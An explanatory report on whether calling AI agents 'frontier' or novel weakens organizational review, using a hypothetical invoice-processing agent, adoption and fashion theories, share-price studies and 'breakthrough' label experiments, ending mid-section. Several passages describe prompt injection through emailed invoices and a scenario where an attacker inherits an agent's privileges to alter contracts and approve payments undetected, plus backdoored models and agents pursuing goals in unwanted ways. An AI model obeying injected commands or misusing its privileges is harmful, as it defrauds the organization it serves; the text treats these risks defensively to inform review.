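# Does novelty framing weaken organizational review of AI agent deployments?

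## What review an AI agent would normally face, and how novelty could weaken it

Organizational review is the set of checks an organization applies to a technology before buying it, connecting it to internal systems or using it. Purchasing staff check the price and the supplier, security staff check what the product can access, and lawyers check the contract and the use of personal data. A review gate is a point in this process where someone can refuse a request or attach conditions to it.

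Novelty framing means presenting a technology as new, frontier, breakthrough or transformative, whatever its actual properties. This framing may weaken review, because a manager who believes a product will transform the business may treat ordinary checks as an obstacle, and a reviewer may feel unqualified to question the product. It could just as easily strengthen review, since an unfamiliar product can make careful people more careful. AI agents are a good test case because vendors often market them as novel and because they need extensive access to be useful.

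### What an AI agent is, and why its access matters

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing a database, as well as producing text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US government's standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and mostly left out chatbots. This limit is sensible because an agent that misreads an invoice can make a wrong payment, while a chatbot running the same model would only produce a wrong sentence, which a reader might not believe.

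Suppose a company wants a tool that reads supplier invoices emailed to staff and enters the payments in the accounting system. The tool needs permission to read mailboxes and create payment entries. A manager submits it for approval as an "email connector". At an otherwise identical company, a manager submits the same software, with the same permissions, as a "frontier AI agent". Both managers attach the same technical sheet, which lists the language model inside the tool.

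*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the closest thing to an official account of what could go wrong with such a tool. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, wrote it with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. The six agencies write that the privileges an organization gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". One of their hypothetical scenarios involves an agent similar to the invoice tool. An organization uses the agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments.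 This triggers no alerts because the logs record the activity as that of a trusted agent.

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so an attacker can write commands into an email and hope that the agent obeys them (prompt injection). Anyone who can email the accounts department can therefore try to give the invoice tool orders without breaking into any system. The potential harm depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A forged instruction may lead to theft if the tool can release money, but only to an odd-looking draft if the tool can do no more than prepare entries for a clerk to approve.

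### The gates, in order

A fairly standard review sequence starts with purchasing, moves through security, privacy and legal review, then risk or model validation, and ends with change approval. Organizations differ in how many steps they have and who carries them out, and in a small firm one person may do the whole review in an afternoon.

At the purchasing gate, a buyer compares suppliers and prices, checks that the vendor is sound, and negotiates terms on support, liability and exit. The buyer can also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components, which ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend for agents. Security and legal staff often learn of a product through the purchase request, so a tool priced below the organization's threshold for formal procurement may miss the later gates as well.

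Security reviewers ask what the product can access and whether it needs that access. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. For the invoice tool, that might mean access to one shared invoices mailbox instead of every employee's, permission to create a payment entry but not to release the money, and no permission to change a supplier's bank details. ASD's ACSC and its partners would also give the tool its own identity, assign separate roles to the component that reads and the component that acts, and check authorization again at every request. Most of this is ordinary security practice. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project to adapt a standard US catalogue of security controls to AI, describes managing AI risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software".

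Staff email contains personal data, so privacy and legal reviewers get involved. In the UK's general data protection law, the section on *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* requires an organization to assess the impact of any data processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk before it begins, and to seek advice from its data protection officer if it has one. The section specifically mentions "new technologies", so novelty is a reason for closer review, but it isn't decisive because the assessor must also consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The lawyers will also want to know who is responsible for a wrong payment.

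Reviewers would next ask whether the tool works well enough for what depends on it. Banks use model risk management to validate, monitor and govern the quantitative models they rely on. Elsewhere, a risk committee may do this job, or nobody may. A validator could run the invoice tool on a few thousand old invoices with known answers, add some forgeries and count the mistakes. But the methods for validating agents are poor. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that evaluation results may change with small changes of wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A weak validation report on an agent may therefore be due more to the limits of current methods than to anyone's enthusiasm for the agent.

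The last gate is change approval, where someone other than the builder agrees to let a new or altered system into production, the live systems the business runs on. With ordinary software, it is usually clear when approval is needed, because somebody has changed the code. An agent's behaviour can also change when somebody edits its written instructions or gives it another tool. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends treating these edits as production changes too, with a risk assessment, a limited trial and a way to roll back. If the invoice tool is given the ability to release payments six months after launch, it should go through change approval again.

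Agents now also make production changes themselves, and there is some sign that organizations are tightening review of these changes. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's August survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% of respondents already allowed some production changes based on automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

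### Novelty framing and real newness

A US presidential order of 29 September 2026 is an unusually clear example of novelty framing. In it, President Trump told executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's stated purpose, quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, was to "reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies". Yet the order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that an existing statute gives artificial intelligence. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which probably covers spam filters.

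On 20 October, NIST duly renamed its security-controls project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, though documents it had already issued keep their old wording. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Dickey observed that the order gave governance programs a terminology problem but left legal definitions unchanged for now. The technology did not change either. None of this shows whether any reviewer behaved differently afterwards.

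Agents do have properties that ordinary software lacks, even if marketing exaggerates their novelty. In its call for evidence, NIST set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, and asked about those that come from the machine-learning model. Attackers may feed the model hostile data during training or use, someone may have planted a backdoor in it, or a model that nobody has tampered with may still cause harm, for instance by achieving its stated goal in a way its owner never wanted.

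*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that existing governance mechanisms cannot express the limits agents need, because engineers designed them for predictable software. Access control, for example, blocks a whole category of action and rarely depends on what the agent did earlier. For the invoice tool, reading a stranger's email is harmless and entering a payment is part of its job. But a fraud would work by getting the tool to enter a payment to a bank account given in that email, and a reviewer who approves the two permissions separately may never consider that sequence.

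Organizations disagree about how much about AI agents is new. ASD's ACSC and its partners regard AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and want organizations to handle them within established security frameworks. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found widespread agreement among respondents to NIST's request that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. For someone reviewing the invoice tool, the practical difference is modest. Each of these views keeps the existing questions about access, and they differ over how many new ones to add, so none seems to justify asking fewer questions.

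"Agent" is both a sales term and an accurate description. A reviewer who reads "email connector" may picture a program that follows fixed rules and never think of prompt injection. In that case, the word "agent" improves the review by conveying a fact. The technical sheet in the invoice example therefore has to be the same under both names, so that any difference in treatment comes from the wording.

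### Four possible effects on review

If the wording does matter, it could affect a review gate in four ways. First, the gate may be *skipped*. For example, a department head might pay for the frontier agent with a company card, connect it to the mailboxes and call it an experiment. No reviewer would see a request, and there might be no record until something went wrong.

A *waiver* is an authorized decision to set a review requirement aside. Here, a senior manager signs a note that lets the tool run for ninety days without a security assessment, reasoning that the company must learn about agents quickly. This may leave as much unchecked as skipping the review would, but someone is responsible for the gap, and the note can set conditions and an end date.

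Review is *thinned* when it takes place but the reviewers ask weaker questions. For example, a security reviewer might ask whether the vendor will train its models on company data, get a reassuring answer, and not ask why the tool needs access to every mailbox. This is probably the hardest effect to detect, because the file looks complete. An auditor would have to compare the questions with those asked about the email connector.

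Novelty framing may instead *intensify* the review. Reviewers may restrict the frontier agent to drafting entries and require a director's signature, while giving the email connector full access the same afternoon. More paperwork does not always mean more scrutiny, though. A committee can spend a month measuring the tool against its AI principles and still miss what matters if it never looks at the payment permission.

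Novelty can also affect each stage of review differently. The same request might avoid competitive purchasing because it is a pilot, then face a longer privacy assessment because the technology is new, so a single verdict on the whole review could mislead. A light review is also sometimes appropriate. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes sorting agents by what they can do on their own, such as running code or modifying documents, so that riskier systems get more scrutiny. An agent that summarizes public web pages could reasonably pass with a few questions, but the invoice tool would need a fuller review under either name.

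### The comparison, and the rival explanations

Showing that novelty framing weakens review would require evidence that the same access request would have been examined more closely under an ordinary label. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that more than half of 3,600 surveyed decision-makers described their AI as able to act independently. These figures are a security concern, but without comparable figures for ordinary software with similar access, they don't show whether novelty framing weakened review. Many email connectors, for example, have presumably also gone live with too many permissions and no audit trail.

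Even if organizations do review AI agents less rigorously than other software, at least five causes unrelated to the novelty label could explain the gap.

- Low price and easy access. An employee can take out a cheap subscription and connect it to a mailbox in a few minutes. If this is the cause, an equally cheap email connector should slip through as often.
- Competitive pressure. Managers who think their rivals are moving faster cut corners on whatever seems urgent, which could as well be a dull logistics package. Review should then loosen and tighten with the pressure, even where the label stays the same.
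- A powerful sponsor. Reviewers seldom refuse the chief executive. The test is whether the chief executive's unglamorous projects get the same easy passage.
- Reviewers' lack of expertise. Someone who has never assessed a language model does not know what to ask. The trouble then lies in real technical newness, and it would persist if the form said "email connector" above the same technical sheet.
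- Ordinary non-compliance. People worked around software rules long before AI. In KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), a syndicated item and weak evidence, the headline figure concerns AI policies alone and so cannot reveal whether staff treat other policies any better.

Some of these explanations compete only partly with novelty framing, because the label may work through them. A chief executive may sponsor the invoice tool because the vendor called it frontier, and a board's fear of falling behind may come from the same brochure. A study that statistically held sponsorship constant would then hide part of the framing's effect. To tell whether the label prompted the sponsorship, researchers have to ask whether the chief executive would have pushed as hard for an email connector. Price is easier to separate from the label, since a subscription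 costs the same under any name. Expertise is harder to separate, because a reviewer who knows email connectors well may decline to judge the same permissions under an unfamiliar name, and from the outside that looks much like ignorance.

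## Theories of technology adoption and the archival studies that test them

Sociologists and management researchers have long tried to explain why organizations adopt innovations whose value they cannot yet judge. Their theories concern the decision to adopt and mostly leave out the checks that come before it, so anything they imply about security or legal review is an inference. One theory can sometimes support opposite inferences. The theories are still relevant to whether novelty weakens review, because several of them explain how a technology's reputation for being new could lead a chief executive to sponsor it or a board to fear rivals.

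### Imitation under uncertainty

Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard textbook on how innovations spread, criticized researchers in the field for a pro-innovation bias, the assumption that innovations benefit the organizations that adopt them. As a result, few researchers have studied how unprofitable innovations spread, according to *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999).

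Rogers was writing about scholars, but a manager could plausibly make the same assumption, though his criticism is no evidence that managers do. A manager who takes the benefits of the invoice tool for granted will ask reviewers how soon it can go live, and the meeting will be about training and dates. The review still happens, but nobody treats refusal as a possible outcome. Managers wouldn't presume the benefits of an email connector in this way, so this would be a real effect of the label.

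In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. Part of their answer was mimetic isomorphism: an organization unsure of the best choice copies another that it considers more legitimate or successful. A reviewer who doesn't know how to test for prompt injection might learn that a respected competitor already uses the invoice tool, and accept that in place of a test.

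However, organizations can copy controls as well as purchases. If the competitor limited its tool to one mailbox and gave it no power to release payments, copying those limits would improve the review. DiMaggio and Powell also described pressure from outsiders an organization depends on, and the shared standards that professionals pick up through training and networks. Either could make a security team stricter. Whether copying weakens or strengthens review probably depends on what outsiders can see. Vendors advertise their customers but rarely publish those customers' permission settings, so purchases should be easier to copy than safeguards.

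Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker added a prediction about timing, based on their study of how civil service reform spread among American cities. Early adopters tend to have a problem that the innovation solves, while later ones often adopt it for other reasons, such as looking legitimate. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson cite a similar finding about companies that organized themselves into separate divisions. From the 1940s to the 1960s, these tended to be companies with diverse businesses, which had the most use for the structure, but the link disappeared after that.

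If the invoice tool follows this pattern, its first buyers will check whether it can handle their invoices, and later buyers will approve it because everyone else has it. Review would then be weakest when the tool was least new, which conflicts with the idea that novelty weakens review. That idea could still hold if vendors keep calling the tool "frontier" long after most firms own it. The timing is also disputed. Tingling and Parent (2002) argue in *Mimetic Isomorphism and Technology Evaluation* that firms copy one another most when competing technologies have just appeared and no standard has won, and that pressure from trading partners and professional norms takes over later.

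### The bandwagon calculation

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf put this kind of reasoning into a formula in 1993. In their model, an organization adopts an innovation if its "bandwagon assessment", *B*, is above zero:

*B* = *I* + (*A* × *n*)

*I* is the organization's own assessment of the return, *A* is ambiguity, and *n* is the proportion of organizations that have already adopted. The documentation for DISim, a program that simulates models of this kind, gives the same formula and also measures adopters as a proportion. A decision is ambiguous when the options, the results or the odds are unclear. This differs from the ordinary uncertainty of a roulette player, who knows every possible result and its odds.

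Suppose a company reviews the invoice tool and expects a loss, which it scores as −2, and half of its peers have already adopted the tool. If ambiguity is 5, peer adoption adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the total is 0.5 and the company adopts the tool. If ambiguity is 1, peer adoption adds only 0.5, so the total is −1.5 and the company rejects the tool, even though its own assessment is the same. At ambiguity 5, the company would adopt the tool once more than 40% of its peers had, but at ambiguity 1 it would reject the tool even if all of them had adopted it, because the total would still be −1.

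The formula also shows how one optimist can start a bandwagon. In an example with ten firms and an ambiguity of 5, each adoption adds 0.5 to the pressure on the rest. The firms' own assessments are 0.2, −0.4, −0.9, −1.4, −1.8, −2, −2.6, −3.2, −3.9 and −5. The first firm expects a small profit and adopts. This raises the second firm's total to 0.1, so it adopts too, which raises the third firm's total to 0.1, and so on until every firm but the tenth has adopted. Eight of the nine adopters expected a loss. If the second firm's review had been slightly harsher, giving −0.6 instead of −0.4, its total would have been −0.1. It would have refused, and so would every firm after it, leaving one adopter instead of nine.

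Researchers disagree about what the pressure to adopt consists of. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson describe theories in which firms fear looking abnormal to the people they depend on, and others in which firms fear falling behind if the innovation succeeds. In a third group of theories, firms assume that earlier adopters know something they don't. The third motive is the most reasonable, but the assumption behind it is reliable only if the earlier adopters did some checking of their own.

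A firm can review carefully and still follow the bandwagon, because management might override the review that produced the −2. The model therefore fits a waiver better than a skipped or thinned review, although reviewers who expect to be overruled may eventually put in less effort.

Novelty framing could affect the result by increasing ambiguity. If the word "frontier" convinces managers that their experience with email connectors is irrelevant to the invoice tool, they will rely more on their peers' choices. A good review would reduce the ambiguity, for example by running the tool on old invoices with known answers to measure its error rate.

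The model leaves out caution, however. In the formula, greater ambiguity can only strengthen the pull of earlier adopters. It never makes a firm wait, run a trial or ask for more tests. To represent a cautious firm, a modeller would need to make ambiguity lower the firm's own assessment of the innovation. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf assumed the direction of the effect, so we can't use their formula to determine whether ambiguity weakens review more often than it strengthens it.

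In their 1999 article, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated groups of 20 organizations that, on average, correctly expected to lose by adopting. They counted adopters instead of using a proportion and gave more weight to those with better reputations. When the firms assessed adoption similarly, almost none went first and no bandwagon formed. Slightly more disagreement led to many adoptions, but much more led to fewer because the next firm in line was often too pessimistic to follow. Bandwagons spread furthest when the firms with the best reputations were also the most optimistic, which may explain why vendors name famous customers. Bandwagons formed even when firms could learn about earlier adopters' losses. These results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation.

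Tingling and Parent tested the model's central step by examining whether other firms' choices can outweigh a finished evaluation among real decision makers. In the summer of 2001, they recruited 348 senior IT and business managers through the mailing list of a Canadian technology magazine. Each manager compared two invented products, with scores of 161 and 156 out of 225, and imagined that their own organization had done the scoring. Some managers also read that a competitor had chosen one of the products.

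| What managers read about a competitor | Number of managers | Chose the higher-scoring product |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 90.8% |
| A competitor chose the lower-scoring product | 93 | 73.1% |
| A high-performing competitor chose the lower-scoring product | 97 | 62.9% |
| A competitor rejected the higher-scoring product | 71 | 74.6% |

Tingling and Parent's conclusion that product evaluations "may be more ornamental than substantive" seems too strong. They deliberately kept the scores within the margin of error, so managers gave up little by switching products. In their invitation, they also compared the choice to the one between VHS and Betamax, the rival video formats of the 1980s. This implied that only one product would survive, which made a competitor's choice useful evidence of which one. Even so, most managers in every group followed the score. The experiment shows that a competitor's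 choice can tip a close decision, but a decision is no longer close once someone finds that a tool can read every employee's mail. Tingling and Parent also described both products as emerging technologies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of imitation.

Tingling and Parent also cite earlier research showing that practitioners ignored formal product evaluations or improvised them case by case, and that many firms had no formal process for acquiring technology. If firms bought ordinary technology this way too, they had less review that novelty could weaken.

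### Fashion and mindful innovation

Abrahamson also developed a theory of management fashion. Baskerville and Myers (2009) applied it to information systems, and define a fashion as a fairly short-lived belief that a technique is at the forefront of rational management. Staw and Epstein (2000) list about a dozen such techniques, including quality circles, matrix organization and re-engineering. Consultants, journalists and management scholars had promoted many of them, but all except the most recent had fallen from favour.

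Because fashions pass, a manager who wants credit for being modern loses some of it with every month of delay. The theory therefore implies that managers will put the most pressure on the slowest review gates. They might seek a waiver for a six-month security assessment but leave a two-day contract check alone, even if the contract check were less useful. They should also care less about speed once the fashion fades. Fashion could also add gates if having an AI governance committee became a sign of good management, but a committee created for show might not check much.

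E. Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller studied how fashionable ideas about information technology reach individual firms. They used the term *organizing vision* to mean a broad idea, shared by vendors, consultants, journalists and users, about what a technology is for and why organizations should want it. "Agents will run the back office" would be an example. Such an idea must be general to appeal to many firms, so it leaves out the details that determine any one firm's results. Swanson and Ramiller call an organization mindful when it works out what an innovation would mean in its own circumstances, and mindless when it adopts the innovation based on the general idea.

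For the invoice tool, a mindful reviewer would ask how many suppliers change their bank details each month and who confirms the changes. A mindless one might approve "an agent for accounts payable" because agents are supposed to be good at that. Both might approve the tool, so an organization's approval rate is weak evidence of how well it reviews. Rejecting every agent because of a frightening article is also mindless, since the reviewer is still judging the general idea of agents rather than the specific tool.

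Swanson and Ramiller's account describes weakened review better than the bandwagon model does, because it concerns which questions people ask. Their account doesn't imply that new technologies always get less thought. An unfamiliar product may make people think about details they would take for granted in a familiar one. For example, a reviewer who has approved forty email connectors may approve the next one without reading the permissions.

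### Theories that predict more scrutiny

In 1965, Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern he called the liability of newness. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and depend on strangers, and they have no settled relationships with customers. The theory therefore predicts that a buyer who understands these risks will press a young vendor harder on the usual purchasing questions.

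Stinchcombe's liability of newness applies to new suppliers, whatever label their products carry. A long-established software company can sell a "frontier AI agent" while a start-up sells an email connector, and the theory predicts more scrutiny of the start-up. A study that found tougher purchasing checks for AI agents would need to account for the age of the vendors before attributing those checks to the label. Stinchcombe was also explaining why organizations fail, and buyers don't necessarily act on that risk.

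Ezra Zuckerman's 1999 study of American stock analysts gives a different reason for caution. Analysts tend to specialize by industry, and Zuckerman found that a company's shares traded at a discount when the specialists in its industries did not cover it. The explanation is that buyers first sort offerings into categories, then compare those within each category. An offering that fits no category is hard to compare, so buyers ignore it or value it less.

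An organization's review forms are categories of this kind. An email connector fits the software form, and a reviewer knows what a normal one looks like. A frontier agent acts partly like software and partly like an outsourced clerk, so the request may go back and forth between departments for months. That would be tougher treatment in one sense, but the delay may not bring closer scrutiny. An agent might also avoid review: if formal review applies only to requests classed as "software", an agent presented as a "digital worker" might not trigger it. Investors can ignore a company they can't classify, but a review team may have to deal with a senior sponsor who keeps pressing for approval.

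Two other sources support the cautious side, though neither is strong evidence. *Improving the Development, Acceptance, and Use of New Technology* suggests that older organizations may become more cautious about untried technology, while newer firms can more easily absorb the risk and have less invested in older methods. It also says that waiting can be wise because new technology is often worse than what it replaces. Tingling and Parent cite a 1998 work by Peet suggesting that extreme uncertainty in choosing technology had led practitioners to use more analytical and financial rigour. This suggestion concerns evaluation directly and is the opposite of what the bandwagon model implies.

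### Companies that followed IT fashions

Archival studies use public records and company data to test whether adopting fashionable technology brings rewards. They measure adoption, reputation, pay and share prices. These measures don't show what reviewers asked or whether anyone skipped a check, so the studies can show a motive for weak review but not whether review was weak.

In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) followed 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies and had reported their spending on eight technologies that were fashionable at some point, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management. Wang counted how often press articles mentioned each company together with a technology whose popularity was rising.

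When these joint mentions rose by 1%, the company's reputation score rose by 0.52% the following year, and its chief executive's salary and bonus rose by about 0.27%. Reputation rose even when the company had not invested in the technology. For every $1 million a company actually invested in fashionable technology, its chief executive typically earned about $45,000 more the next year, regardless of how the company performed. Each $1 million was also associated with a 0.66-point rise in reputation, on a scale from 1 to 10. That rate can't hold for large budgets, since $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale past the top.

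These results fit the idea that a powerful sponsor may benefit from a fashionable label. A chief executive whose pay rises whether or not the project works has less reason to welcome a slow security assessment, and might even encourage staff to use unapproved AI tools. Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked, which gives sponsors a reason to hurry. These findings are correlations, however. Ambitious chief executives may both negotiate higher pay and buy new technology, and journalists may write more about companies whose reputations are already improving.

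Press mentions alone made no difference to company performance. Companies that invested more than their peers in fashionable technology did worse the next year but better by the third. The weaker early results could come from careless evaluation or from the normal cost of installing a large system and training people to use it. The later gains suggest that many of these purchases were sound, whatever prompted them. Wang notes that most of the eight technologies became part of everyday work, while many companies abandoned quality circles once the practice went out of fashion.

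In an earlier paper, Wang argued that the popularity of a concept in discussions of IT increases adoption of the technology behind it. Moser (2011), in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*, goes further, saying that organizations neglect a balanced view of risk and return when they evaluate fashionable technology. This is very close to the claim that novelty weakens review. But one of the works Moser cites in support is Wang's 2010 study, which measured press mentions, budgets, reputation, pay and performance. Those figures would be the same whether a company evaluated a fashionable technology rigorously or carelessly before spending heavily on it.

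### Share prices after dotcom and blockchain announcements

The dotcom boom allowed a test of labels, because a company could change its name without changing its business. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that changed their names to internet-related ones. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than would otherwise be expected. They found a similar gain whether or not a company had much to do with the internet, and no sign that the gain faded afterwards. Rau later wrote that in hot markets investors buy firms with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

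Other studies found less dramatic effects. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, also found that share prices and trading rose after companies added ".com" to their names, but the reaction was significantly larger when the new name came with other strategic moves, so investors paid some attention to substance. *What's in a Name?*, a study of 107 listed Australian companies that changed their names between 1995 and 1999, found some evidence that share prices fell, especially after major changes. Only some of them took dotcom names, so the study mainly shows that a new name doesn't help by itself.

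The dotcom results are compatible with Zuckerman's finding that investors penalized companies that were hard to classify. By the late 1990s, "dotcom" was a category that investors knew and wanted to own, so taking the name made a company easier to classify, and investors rewarded it. "AI agent" may now work in a similar way inside organizations. If so, the label would influence reviewers because the category is popular, and they might be much less receptive to a new product without a popular name.

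Blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin, produced a similar episode in 2017. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Cheng, De Franco and colleagues examined 8-K filings, which US public companies submit to report significant events. Between 2009 and mid-2018, 224 companies filed 736 of these reports mentioning blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. The researchers classified each company's first report about blockchain as describing either an existing activity, such as a product, or a speculative one, such as a vague plan. Speculative reports rose sharply in the last quarter of 2017, along with the price of Bitcoin.

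Share prices rose in the seven days around the speculative reports, and rose more when Bitcoin was doing well. Cheng and colleagues concluded that investors had overreacted. Feng, Li and colleagues point out that the gain was temporary, unlike the lasting gain that Cooper and colleagues found for dotcom names.

Two broader studies estimated the size of the effect. *I am a blockchain too* covered 713 announcements by companies around the world and found an average gain of about 5% on the day, with larger gains for speculative announcements. Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, found that shares rose by close to 13% when news first came out that a company was investing in blockchain. On average, prices then fell back over the next three months, but the pattern differed sharply with the credibility of the investment. Blockchain's novelty also drew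 criticism at the time, as both the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the financial press worried about speculative announcements.

Investors are a poor stand-in for reviewers. An investor who doubts a label can still buy the shares and sell them to someone who believes it, so a price rise doesn't prove that buyers were fooled. A security reviewer can't hand a bad approval on to someone else. Experiments on novelty bias are more direct because they can change the label while keeping the product and the person's task the same. A more basic limitation of the blockchain data is that many speculative announcements described only vague plans, with no software, contract or permissions, so there may have been nothing yet for anyone inside the company to review.

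## Experiments on labels such as "breakthrough" and "AI"

Some of the clearest experiments on novelty labels come from medicine, because US law made "breakthrough" an official term in 2012. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug a breakthrough therapy if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. In ordinary speech a breakthrough is a definitive advance, so people who don't know the official meaning may expect too much of the drug.

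### How the public reads "breakthrough"

In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues (2015) gave 597 American adults one of five short descriptions of a new lung cancer drug. They took the facts from an FDA press release about a real drug, which the agency had approved because it shrank tumours. The plainest version explained that the drug met the FDA's breakthrough criteria but did not use the word "breakthrough". A second version added that word to the same facts, and a third added "promising" instead.

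The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs* reports that 11% of people who read the plain version rated the drug very or completely effective, compared with 23% of those who read "breakthrough" and 25% of those who read "promising". The share who considered the evidence strong or extremely strong was 43% with the plain version, 59% with "breakthrough" and 63% with "promising". AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) swaps the figures for the two words, but their effects were similar either way.

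That similarity complicates the case against novelty framing. "Promising" is praise with no official standing. Krishnamurti told Consultant360 that Congress requires the FDA to use "breakthrough", but the agency doesn't have to use "promising". If a mild compliment works as well as an official claim of a major advance, the effect may come from praise in general. Calling the invoice tool "dependable" in a brochure might then win as much goodwill as calling it "frontier".

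The last two versions kept "breakthrough" and added an explanation that the FDA had relied on tumour shrinkage, that nobody had established a benefit for survival or symptoms, and that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials. The final version changed "may be" to "is". Among people who read "breakthrough" without an explanation, 31% wrongly believed that the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 16% of those who read the first explanation and 10% of those who read the second. The explanation more or less gave readers the answer, so the lower figures don't show that they understood the label any better. They do suggest an easy precaution, writing on the request form what nobody has tested, such as how the invoice tool handles forged invoices.

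Participants also chose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, and 92% picked the one described as a breakthrough. According to the trial's registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, participants read that one option was a breakthrough drug "newly approved by the FDA", while the other had shown early promise but had "not been shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms". News reports presented the drugs as equivalent, but someone who ignored the word "breakthrough" could sensibly prefer the drug with no stated weakness, so the 92% doesn't measure the label's effect.

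The participants were members of the public, answering alone about a drug they would never take. They are more like the manager who reads a brochure and asks for the invoice tool than the security reviewer who receives the technical sheet.

### Physicians and the same word

Physicians are a closer match for trained reviewers. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards and Perceptions of the "Breakthrough Therapy" Designation* (Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 692 American internists and specialists, 60% of those contacted. Many misunderstood the designation. About half thought that a drug needed strong evidence, such as randomized trials, to earn it, and 77% thought it meant there was high-quality evidence that the drug worked better than existing ones.

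When asked to choose between two new drugs, 94% of respondents chose the one called a breakthrough. Kesselheim and colleagues describe the drugs as identical because both met the legal definition of a breakthrough, but they gave the other drug the same unflattering description that the public had read, so this figure has the same flaw as the 92% figure.

A second test in the survey avoids the flaw but has received much less attention. Kesselheim and colleagues randomly gave each physician one of four versions of a press release about an invented lung cancer drug, again approved because it shrank tumours. The table combines physicians who agreed strongly with each statement and those who agreed somewhat.

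| Version of the press release | Physicians | Strong evidence of benefit | Drug improves survival | Would suggest it to late-stage patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 180 | 61% | 64% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" | 147 | 59% | 63% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" and the speed of review | 179 | 55% | 60% | 89% |
| With "breakthrough" and a warning that the effect on survival was unknown | 181 | 48% | 50% | 89% |

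The word alone made almost no difference. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in belief in strong evidence, from 13 points lower to 8 points higher. Among the public, the comparable rise was at least 16 points, although the two studies worded the question differently. So the best available test on professionals gives little evidence that a novelty label sways them once they have the facts.

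The warning changed what physicians believed but hardly changed what they would do. That may be reasonable, since patients with late-stage lung cancer have few alternatives. Even so, a warning in the invoice tool's file may not stop its approval, because reviewers might accept that nobody has tested the tool for prompt injection and sign anyway.

Nearly three quarters of the physicians in the survey also wrongly believed that FDA approval typically means a drug is as effective as others already approved for the same condition. They assumed that an earlier check covered more than it did, a mistake that has little to do with novelty. A lawyer who sees "security approved" on the form for either the invoice tool or the email connector could make the same mistake.

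Knowledge of the rules varies between professions. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards and the Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, surveyed 226 pharmacists in advanced clinical practice, and 78% answered at least two of three questions about the designation correctly, compared with 47% of the physicians. This may be because pharmacists deal with drug approvals more often. If so, a reviewer who has handled several AI agents should be harder to mislead than one who has handled none.

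Participants from both professions answered alone, without a patient in front of them. Physicians can't demand another trial of a drug, whereas a security reviewer can refuse access until the vendor supplies a test. Reviewing as a team might weaken a label's effect, because one sceptic can raise a question that everyone else forgot. It might also strengthen the effect if an enthusiastic director speaks first.

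### The word and the official fast track

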